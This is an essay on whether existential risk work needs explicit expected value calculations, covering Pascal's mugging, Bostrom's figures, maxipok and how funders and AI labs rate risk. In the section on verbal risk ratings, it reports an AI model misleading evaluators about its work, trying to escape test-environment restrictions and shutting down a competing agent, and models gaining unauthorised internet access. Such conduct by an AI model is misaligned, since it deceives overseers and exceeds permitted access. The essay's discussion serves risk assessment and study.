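# Expected Value Calculations and Qualitative Judgement in Existential Risk Work

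## Expected value and existential risk: the basic ideas

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. His original definition, which appears in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covered both the end of intelligent life that began on Earth and a permanent and drastic cut in what such life could become. Asteroids, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence are among the usual candidates.

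Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone would be too narrow, because humanity could survive and still lose most of what it could have had. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime whose technology lets it control the whole world permanently. Extinction itself is a catastrophe only if it comes early, since humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life. Some people doubt that even early extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because they care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness.

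People who work on existential risks have to decide which risks deserve money and attention. One method is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its value. Many people in the field use argument and judgement instead, and people disagree about whether they can do without the multiplication.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and it can be poorly supported by the evidence. Greaves distinguishes credences from evidential probabilities, which depend on how strongly the evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. The distinction matters for existential risk because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency.

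The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The online textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The first option saves 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives in expectation and the second saves 0.5 × 150 = 75, so the first has the higher expected value. But it also has a 90% chance of saving no one, and a reader who hesitates over it for that reason has noticed a risk that the expected value alone doesn't show.

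Most decision theorists nonetheless think that a rational person prefers the option with the highest expected value. They use "utility" for the number that represents how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to this theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. The first and third are especially serious for existential risk, where the value at stake may be enormous and the probabilities are hard to estimate.

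### A standard and a way of deciding

Expected value can serve as a standard of what is best, and a person can accept that standard without deciding by explicit calculation. Deciding by explicit calculation means working out an expected value from stated probabilities and values, then acting on the result. Deciding by qualitative judgement means weighing arguments and evidence without such a calculation.

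Utilitarians, who judge acts by the well-being they produce, have said this from the start. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that nobody should expect to run his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares the moral agent to a golfer, who plans a shot without computing the physical forces that govern the ball's flight. An investor is perhaps a closer parallel. A good investment is one with a high total return, but the investor may do best by buying an index fund and not trying to forecast returns.

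In *Act utilitarianism*, the philosopher Amanda Askell describes a gun with a misaligned sight, which hits the target only if the shooter points it two feet to the right. Calculation can be similarly misaligned, because people leave out effects that are hard to see. Her example is a man who promises to watch a purse and then gives it to the first needy stranger. He has counted the stranger's gain but forgotten the effect on trust.

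None of this justifies skipping expected value calculations in general. Askell thinks that the drawbacks of calculating are smaller for large decisions, such as how to allocate a big budget, what policy a government should adopt or which career to follow. There is time to be careful, calculating rarely conflicts with honesty or keeping promises, and the stakes can justify the effort. Much of the work on existential risk consists of decisions like these. The distinction therefore leaves room for qualitative judgement but doesn't show that it does better than calculation. Anyone who accepts the standard still needs a reason to think that judgement does better.

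### Baseline risk and the chance of making a difference

The baseline risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens if nothing more is done. It is easy to confuse with the chance of making a difference, which is the probability that an action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

Suppose that the baseline risk of extinction is 10% and that a programme would cut it to 9.9%. The programme then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction. Out of 1,000 imagined runs of history, humanity survives in 900 without the programme's help, goes extinct in 99 despite it, and survives in one because of it. If extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, the programme saves about eight million lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

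We can tell little from the 10% alone about whether the programme is worth having. A second programme that cut a different extinction risk from 1% to 0.8% would do twice as much good, though the baseline is ten times smaller. The baseline still matters, because no programme can remove more risk than there is, and because estimates often multiply the baseline by the fraction of it that a programme would remove. According to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen assumes that the risk of extinction from AI over the next hundred years is 0.1% and that $1 billion of safety spending would remove a hundredth of it. The product is an absolute reduction of 1 in 100,000, which she regards as conservative.

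The phrase "reduces the risk by 1%" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a relative cut of 1% or a cut of one percentage point. The programme in the example cuts a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a relative cut of 1%. A cut of one percentage point would be ten times as large.

The chance is smaller still for an individual. If 1,000 people contribute equally to the programme, each accounts on average for one part in a million. Ordinary safety work involves similarly small probabilities. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives the example of airline pilots, who rehearse engine failures that most of them will never face. An engine failure brings down an airliner on fewer than one flight in a million, and one pilot's diligence removes only part of that risk, but people still consider the rehearsals sensible. Lewis proposes one in a million as a cautious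 threshold. People routinely pay to reduce or insure against risks at or above that level, so a probability that small is not in itself a reason to dismiss the work.

Kosonen raises a related difficulty about groups. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, many people might each be able to launch a defence that would probably make no difference, even though many launched together would almost certainly stop it. If everyone ignored small chances, nobody would launch. She concludes that people plausibly ought to consider what the whole group can achieve as well as their own part in it. This conclusion is about how people should choose, and each person's chance of making a difference is still small.

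### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The standard warning about multiplying small probabilities by large values comes from the seventeenth century. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who cannot know whether God exists should still bet that He does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the argument, salvation has infinite value and every other outcome has some finite value. Let p be the person's credence that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the finite values. Then:

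- EV of betting on God = ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞
- EV of betting against God = f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite

Betting on God has the higher expected value as long as the probability p that God exists is above zero, whether p is a half or one in a trillion. Evidence about God's existence therefore doesn't affect the choice unless it reduces p to zero.

Some critics of Pascal's wager deny that any outcome could have infinite value. Others point out that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so every option has infinite expected value and the calculation can't rank them.

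Neither reply helps when the stakes are finite, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which gave the problem its name. He imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

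Yudkowsky agrees that the threat is absurdly improbable, but worries that it may not be improbable enough to offset the number of victims. Under one formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis's probability depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, with longer programs making it less probable. Magic powers take a long program, so they start with a tiny probability. Naming a huge number adds very little to the program, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability falls. The stranger might instead kill the people *because* he received the money, but the two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Otherwise, even a tiny difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 outweighs everything else. A human would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI built to follow the calculation wherever it led, and he offered no solution.

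*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal declines because he puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the value. Pascal reasonably replies that a larger promise is harder to keep and that he doubts the man has so much money, so his credence falls as the offer rises.

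The mugger then changes the currency. He says that he has magic powers and can deliver any finite quantity of happy life. Pascal, who values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000 and has no aversion to risk, puts the probability that the man has such powers *and* will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be a fair trade, with one expected day gained for one day given up. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

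(1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion days = 100 days

Pascal gives up one day for an expectation of 100 and hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake, if it is one, is to commit to a single probability for every possible promise before he hears the promise. The mugger can then name whatever number he needs. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes one reply, which restores the defence that worked for money. If the credence that someone can affect a given number of people falls in proportion to that number, a larger promise no longer raises the expectation. Other replies are to ignore probabilities below some threshold, or to accept the arithmetic and pay. In the alley, Pascal acts on what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that even a tiny probability of a good enough outcome can be better than any certain modest good.

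The future could contain a vast number of people, according to estimates by Bostrom and others, so even a small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe could outweigh any more certain good. The dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* bases its mugging on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than on magic.

People who work on AI safety are often accused of falling for Pascal's mugging, and a common reply is that the baseline risk is not tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that they put the chance of extinction within a decade at figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and that none of them argues from odds of one in a sextillion. This answers critics who think the catastrophe is far-fetched, but not those who doubt that anyone can do much about it.

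In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that whether an offer is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance that accepting it makes a difference, not on the baseline risk. In Thornley's example, God tosses a coin that gives everyone a 50% chance of hell, and a stranger promises to prevent this outcome in return for a wallet. The baseline risk is high, but the chance that handing over the wallet makes any difference is as small as in Bostrom's original mugging case. Thornley believes that people in AI safety do have a large enough chance of making a difference, but this is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

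### Four jobs for the arithmetic

The question whether existential risk work can do without expected value arithmetic covers several uses of it, and the answer may differ for each.

One use of expected value calculations is to show that existential risk work matters at all. Greaves observes that, because the possible catastrophes are so large, even a tiny reduction in their probability could plausibly have very high expected value. Someone who already believes that there is a 10% chance of extinction this century, and that people can do something about it, may not need such a calculation to be convinced.

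A rough ranking of the risks may be enough when their probabilities are far apart. For example, Lewis puts the rate of "planet killer" asteroid impacts at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, far below the probabilities of the risks that most people in the field work on. When the probabilities are close, or when one catastrophe would destroy much more value than another, a ranking made without calculation is less reliable.

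The arithmetic might also help funders choose between projects. Baseline risk is a poor guide, as we saw with the programme that cut a 1% risk to 0.8%. Funders have to compare each project's chance of making a difference and its cost, whether or not anyone writes the figures down.

The last job is to set limits on spending or on permitted danger. A government may agree that a risk deserves attention and still have to decide whether reducing it by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion or $100 billion. A laboratory planning an experiment with a remote chance of disaster has to decide how small that chance must be. Calling the disaster "very unlikely" does not settle this, because the phrase covers both one in a thousand and one in a billion, and a laboratory might reasonably accept only the second.

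## How researchers, funders and laboratories decide in practice

Bostrom (2013) writes in *Existential Risks FAQ* that nobody can rigorously quantify total existential risk. People who had examined the question typically put the risk for this century at 10–20%, but Bostrom warns that these figures rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the real risk might be substantially higher or lower.

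Some risks are easier to estimate than others. For asteroids, researchers can study the craters of past impacts, search the sky for objects on a collision course and use a damage model to estimate what an impact of a given size would do. For climate change, they can run simulations. They have no comparable record for engineered pathogens or superintelligent machines. For these, Bostrom suggests working out which capabilities are physically possible, which safeguards are feasible and in what strategic setting people would use the technology. This produces an argument, and anyone who wants a probability has to judge its strength. Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to consider only the risks that are easy to quantify, which he says are also the smaller ones.

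Bostrom's FAQ compares several ways of reducing risk, almost entirely in words. More money for mapping large asteroids would probably remove a modest fraction of the asteroid risk, but that risk is small. A permanently staffed underground refuge might be somewhat more cost-effective, since its occupants could survive many kinds of catastrophe. Research on existential risk is a strong candidate for the best option, because so few people had studied the subject that nobody knew which measures worked best. Bostrom gives no costs for these options and offers his rule of thumb, maxipok, only as an aid to setting priorities.

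### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to do as much good as they can, make such comparisons more systematically. They ask how much good solving a problem would do (its importance), how much of it extra effort would solve (its tractability) and how little effort it already receives (its neglectedness).

These ideas can be defined so that they multiply together:

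good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The first bracket is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the good done by each extra dollar.

Suppose a catastrophe has a baseline risk of 5%, doubling spending on prevention would remove a tenth of that risk, and the world now spends $100 million a year. Another $100 million would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. If the world already spent $10 billion a year, the same $100 million would increase spending by only 1% and, assuming the benefit is proportional to the increase, cut the risk by 0.005 percentage points, a hundredth as much. This is why people who use the framework care so much about how neglected a risk is.

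When people put numbers on all three factors, the framework is an expected value calculation done in steps. Many people instead give each factor a rough score, or just call a problem "large" and "highly neglected". Scores work tolerably well if each extra point stands for a fixed multiple, such as a factor of ten, because adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Words are less reliable, because a "highly neglected" problem might have a tenth of another problem's funding or a thousandth of it, and the difference could reverse the ranking.

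Tractability is usually the hardest factor to judge. Anyone can look up roughly what the world spends on a problem, and people have at least debated how large the main risks are. But there is very little evidence about how likely extra money is to make a difference, so the share of a risk it would remove is hard to estimate. A problem may also be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do about it. The framework applies to whole problems, so a funder who has used it to choose a problem still has to choose among applicants.

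### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the most important funder of existential risk work. Longterm Wiki reports that many people consider it the world's largest funder of AI safety work, and that about $336 million, or 12% of its grants since 2014, has gone to that field. It practises what it calls hits-based giving, funding many projects that could well fail in order to find a few that succeed on a very large scale.

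*Cost-Effectiveness*, Coefficient Giving's current account of how it compares grants, shows that hits-based giving can be thoroughly numerical. The funder first recommends how to divide money among broad causes, then compares grants within each cause. Its unit of benefit is the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Giving a dollar to someone who earns $500 a year counts for 100 units, because the funder assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone. A year of healthy life counts for about 100,000 units.

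A grant should normally produce at least 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50. The funder would be equally willing to accept a near-certain return of 3,000 units per dollar or a 10% chance of 30,000, since 0.1 × 30,000 = 3,000. Hits-based giving is therefore expected value reasoning applied to long shots, and the funder does not require strong evidence that any particular grant will work.

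One funder's worked example is a $350,000 grant to a team developing a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. For the scanner to have a sizable effect, regulatory bodies must validate its accuracy, and national regulators in countries where lead paint is a serious problem must use it and then get lead out of the paint market. The funder estimates the probability of each step under several scenarios and multiplies its best guesses together. It expects the project to cut the worldwide burden of lead by 0.16%, which is worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, or $2.3 billion in the funder's units. The return is about 6,500 units per dollar, more than three times the funder's minimum.

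A similar estimate for AI safety research would need the chance that the research succeeds, that AI companies adopt it, and that adopting it prevents a catastrophe. The last of these would be a guess, because no such catastrophe has happened, whereas the lead estimate can use measurements of how lead affects people. Coefficient Giving says its methods are most developed for global health and wellbeing, though it applies similar principles elsewhere. Its account includes no worked example of a grant to reduce existential risk.

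Cost-effectiveness estimates do influence large grants in global health. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, reports that Coefficient Giving renewed its support with $175 million for 2026. One reason was a new estimate that GiveWell's recommendations are about as cost-effective, at the margin, as the funder's other global health opportunities.

Coefficient Giving treats its numerical estimates as an aid. It may skip a full analysis when a grant is very small or hard to model, and it also considers the quality of a grantee's leadership and the advice of experts. It worries that models overvalue whatever is easy to measure, and so undervalue things like basic research and policy change. The philosopher Chappell defends this general attitude in *Good Judgment with Numbers* (2024). He wants people to use good judgement informed by quantities, rather than blindly obey an algorithm or dismiss numbers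 as irrelevant to ethics.

Hits-based giving is harder to justify by its results when the aim is to prevent extinction. A funder that makes twenty independent grants, each with a 10% chance of a hit, has an 88% chance of at least one hit. After some years it can see which grants succeeded and adjust. If each grant instead has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction, twenty of them have about a 1 in 50,000 chance between them. Even if one of them did prevent extinction, no one could tell whether humanity would have survived without it.

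A funder can observe smaller successes along the way, such as companies adopting a safety technique or a law passing. A good record of these is some evidence that the funder chooses well. But a law can pass without making anyone safer, and the funder still has to judge how much each success reduces the risk.

### Did effective altruists lower their standards?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks effective altruists have been inconsistent about cost-effectiveness analysis. In the fourth and fifth parts of a 2023 blog series on how they form their beliefs, he complains that they once demanded such analysis but stopped demanding it for long-term causes.

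smountjoy, in *The value of cost-effectiveness analysis*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the change. Some effective altruists used to dismiss political action because it had no detailed cost-effectiveness analysis. Some of the same people now promote work on the long-term future that has no such analysis either, or only a sketchy one. Thorstad asks whether they discovered new arguments against cost-effectiveness analysis or came to see more force in arguments they had previously rejected. He would like to know what the arguments were and when they became influential. Otherwise, he says, critics may suspect that the explanation is "sociological rather than philosophical".

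When critics said that effective altruism neglected political and economic reform, one defence was that most of them had never offered even a simple quantitative case for the reforms they preferred. *Could I have some more systemic change please sir*, a forum post, argues that because effective altruists take small chances of very large benefits seriously when the subject is extinction, they should do the same for a small chance of changing a political system that affects millions of people.

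In *Epistemics (Part 1: Introduction)*, Thorstad (2023) also asks whether the habit of stating credences makes authors look more certain than they are, so Thorstad's complaint is not a general call for more numbers. The two worries are compatible, because a person can state a 10% chance of extinction from AI without ever estimating how much a million dollars would reduce that risk.

smountjoy, who admits to having changed sides, believes that the reason was a fresh look at the arguments, but agrees with Thorstad that the whole situation "smells like motivated reasoning". The post also recalls an explanation from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy and who has his own reasons for distrusting rough estimates. As smountjoy remembers it, Karnofsky began with a narrow range of causes because those were the ones he could make progress on, and widened the range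 as he learned more. He had insisted on cost-effectiveness analysis for practical reasons and never as a matter of philosophical principle. If that is right, Karnofsky at least didn't reverse himself, though it doesn't clear people who rejected political action outright for want of a spreadsheet.

A different reply is that this kind of modelling does not suit questions about the long-term future. When Kaleem (2024) asked the forum for estimates in *Cost effectiveness of Longtermist interventions*, a commenter called JWS answered that such estimates were, to a significant extent, impossible by definition. Someone comparing malaria nets with vitamin A supplements can fund both, run randomised trials and correct the model. Work aimed at the distant future does not give feedback soon enough for that, and nobody can run a trial on whether arms races lead to war or whether a totalitarian government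 could last forever.

Expected value is also hard to calculate for smaller decisions. A researcher choosing between two jobs in AI safety might care about being free to pick projects, being able to speak publicly and staying flexible in case the field changes. To compare the jobs by expected value, the researcher would have to express all of these in the same unit as the research itself. That could take many months, and most of the inputs would still be guesses.

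This is a good reason not to expect estimates as firm as those for malaria nets, but a weaker reason to prefer intuition. Medicine is harder to test than physics, but a doctor's hunch about a drug is still a poor substitute for a trial. Someone who says that modelling works badly for long-term questions needs to show that judgement works better, and judgement suffers from the same lack of feedback. The reply also applies to political reform, which is hard to test too. If it excuses long-term causes, it should have excused political action as well, so Thorstad's charge of inconsistency stands against anyone who rejected political action and embraced long-term causes.

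Another commenter on smountjoy's post argued that errors matter less in long-term work than in politics, because a well-meant political plan can easily do harm, whereas a mistaken pandemic plan might at worst eliminate ordinary flu by accident. Someone else pointed out that AI safety work can backfire by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, and that publicity about biological risks can spread hazardous information. These serious possibilities make it hard to defend a looser standard for long-term work on the ground that mistakes are harmless.

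Some people have produced estimates. The EA Forum's *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, an index of posts on the subject, lists a set from July 2023 in which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, analysed AI safety programmes. In Kaleem's thread, one commenter cited an estimate from the research group CEARCH that lobbying for limits on nuclear arsenals is 5,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The commenter's own guess was about 10 times, and they put pandemic preparedness at about a quarter as cost-effective as those charities.

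Explicit calculation is possible for long-term causes, but two people's estimates for the same intervention can differ by a factor of 500. Both estimates favour the nuclear work over GiveWell's charities, so a donor choosing between those options could act on either estimate, but they would tell the donor almost nothing about how the nuclear work compares with something 100 times as good as GiveWell's charities.

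### Risk ratings in words

AI companies have to make a related judgement about their own products. Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the company's safety policy as relying on flexibility and "strong argument", with a new risk report every three to six months.

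These reports give their risk ratings in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was again "very low" in February 2026, then rose to "low" in August. The Japanese technology site ITmedia attributes the change to the behaviour of the model Claude Mythos 5 in tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get round the restrictions of its test environment and, in a workspace it shared with competing agents, shut one of them down.

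The public version of the August report says the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the boundary between the ratings is evidently imprecise. Because neither rating has a number attached, an outsider can't tell whether the company thinks the risk rose by half or tenfold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reaches its rating through eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which ITmedia explains as abilities that ordinary benchmarks don't reveal. Another is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that the company has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims lead to that conclusion:

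- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes of an adversarial design suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The company's alignment tests suggest that it is unlikely to be present.

A later claim is that, if such misalignment exists after all, the company's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

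The chance of a catastrophe by this route is the chance that the misalignment exists multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic estimates both of these chances, and the overall chance, in words rather than numbers.

Verbal judgements make it difficult to check how separate findings combine. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of two tests. If the tests are independent, it has a 1% chance of passing both. But if it passes by recognising tests and behaving well during them, the same trick may work on both, in which case the chance stays close to 10%. Several findings of "unlikely" therefore justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic is aware of the problem, and its list of limitations includes the possibilities that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and that dangerous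 abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied less on Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training the models to behave well, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

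The reason AI models are rated low-risk affects how long the rating will last. If the risk is low because the models have good aims, it might stay low as they improve, but if it is low because they lack ability, it has to be reassessed for each more capable model.

The reviewers left a good deal unconfirmed. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples found only in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

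One of the main kinds of evidence is what a company sees its models do in everyday use. If it finds nothing alarming, it can take some comfort, but only to the extent that it would have noticed a problem. In an October filing, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The same filing describes four models that gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, after an evaluation partner mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The company found no sign that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

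Other evidence concerns what a model can do. To review an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on its own measurement of the model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model that can only manage short tasks is less likely to carry out a long and complicated plan without help. METR also used outside research, preliminary results from unreleased tests, the technical document that Anthropic publishes with each model, and a fuller version of the report than the public one. Readers have to judge how far this evidence lowers the probability of a catastrophe, because none of it measures how often catastrophes occur.

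Reviewers can reject a verbal rating without proposing a number of their own. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research and development, where AI systems do scientific or technical work themselves, as very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating.

METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, when it examined the corresponding part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

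## The view that the case is an expected value argument

The best-known argument for prioritizing existential risk over other problems multiplies the value an existential catastrophe would destroy by the reduction in its probability. On this argument, the loss would be so large that even a tiny reduction in probability does more good, in expectation, than almost anything else a person could do.

The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why the loss would be so large by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would disagree. With eight billion people alive, a war that killed everyone would cause only 80 million more deaths than the 99% war, but it would also end a human history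 that might have continued for another billion years.

### Bostrom's figures

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom quotes Parfit and puts numbers on that history. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether they already exist.

If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, they live 10¹⁸ years between them, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. That is ten quadrillion lives. Bostrom then considers cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the cut is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million:

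10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Achieving this tiny reduction does as much good, in expectation, as saving a hundred million lives, as the paper correctly states. Bostrom's FAQ of the same year gives the value as ten times that of a billion lives, or 10¹⁰ lives, which is a hundred times too high. That figure would be correct for a reduction of one in a million, so the error may come from overlooking the words "of one percentage point".

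Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ as conservative, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With both included, he puts the lower bound at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and multiplies it by a much smaller cut in risk, one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

1% × 10⁵² lives × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Both the paper and the FAQ give the result as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10²⁰ lives, which is ten billion times too small. A reader asked about the mismatch in a forum post titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*.

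Neither mistake affects Bostrom's conclusion, since 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ lives are both far more than the billion he compares them with. A defender can take this as a sign that the argument is robust. It also suggests that the enormous size of the future persuaded readers and that hardly anyone relied on the results of the multiplication.

The calculations depend on the assumption that averting one catastrophe secures all 10¹⁶ lives, which is true only if no later catastrophe prevents them. Thorstad has built a model of repeated risk to challenge this assumption. Bostrom also warns in a note that tiny probabilities and infinite values raise unresolved problems for this kind of ethics.

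### Maxipok

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, follows from the multiplication in a few steps. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe and V the average value of the future if it does. A future after such a catastrophe is worth almost nothing by comparison, so:

expected value ≈ P × V

If nobody can do much to change V, every option has the same V, and the best option is the one with the highest P. Maxipok is the rule that people should choose that option.

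A funder who accepts maxipok can compare programmes without estimating the size of the future population. A programme that cuts existential risk by 0.2 percentage points is twice as good as one that cuts it by 0.1, whether V is 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵². Bostrom writes that, given certain assumptions, the problem of deciding rightly "simplifies to that of following the maxipok principle".

The funder still has to judge probabilities, because the rule doesn't show which programme raises P more. V also matters again when the alternative is a different kind of good. To compare a cut in existential risk of 0.1 percentage points with a million malaria nets, the funder needs to know how much the future is worth, or at least that it is worth a great deal.

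*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, argues against the assumption that V is fixed. In its example, governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the whole future 5% less valuable. Ignoring other risks, the expected value is 0.99 × V without the world government and 1 × 0.95V with it. Under maxipok, they should form the world government because P is higher, even though the expected value is 0.04V lower.

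The paper separates the two effects. If P₀ and V₀ describe what happens by default, and P₁ and V₁ what happens after some action, then:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

For the world government, this is 0.01V − 0.05V = −0.04V. Maxipok is safe only when the second term is small, which would be true if almost every likely future were either excellent or nearly worthless. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply in this way.

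Futures might divide like that if any reasonably good civilisation tends to improve until it is close to the best possible. The Forethought paper doubts this. A permanent dictator could run a society of almost any quality, and might never learn what is good, or not care once they did. The authors still think that reducing existential risk is important. But if they are right that people can also shape the values and institutions that last, a funder who wants the best option has to estimate V after all. V is much harder to estimate than the rough size of the future.

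### Greaves and MacAskill's estimate

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make the comparison with ordinary charity explicit. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. The paper's benchmark for doing good in the near future is malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.

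For AI, they say there is no hard quantitative evidence. Experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1–10%. To be cautious, they assume, as Kosonen does, that the risk over the coming century is 0.1% and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of it. The absolute reduction in risk is again 1 in 100,000.

Each $100 buys one ten-millionth of this reduction, or 10⁻¹². Its value depends on how many people would live in the future if catastrophe were avoided. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, but they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, a figure for people who expect humanity to stay on Earth and last about as long as a typical mammal species.

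| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Every kind of work on extinction risk beats bed nets by an enormous margin on the main estimate, but only AI safety does on the smallest estimate. The figure for AI safety also has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figure draws on a measured rate of impacts, whereas the 1% for AI spending is a judgement.

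The main estimate is also large because it includes outcomes that may be very unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that there would be 10³⁶ future lives if biological humans filled the Milky Way. A credence of 0.01% in that outcome adds 10³² lives to the expected number, far more than the scenarios in which humanity stays on Earth contribute.

At these cautious probabilities, AI safety saves more lives per dollar in expectation than nets only if future lives count. If only the eight billion people now alive counted, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them would be worth 80,000 lives. At $1 billion, that is $12,500 per life, about three times the price of saving a life with nets.

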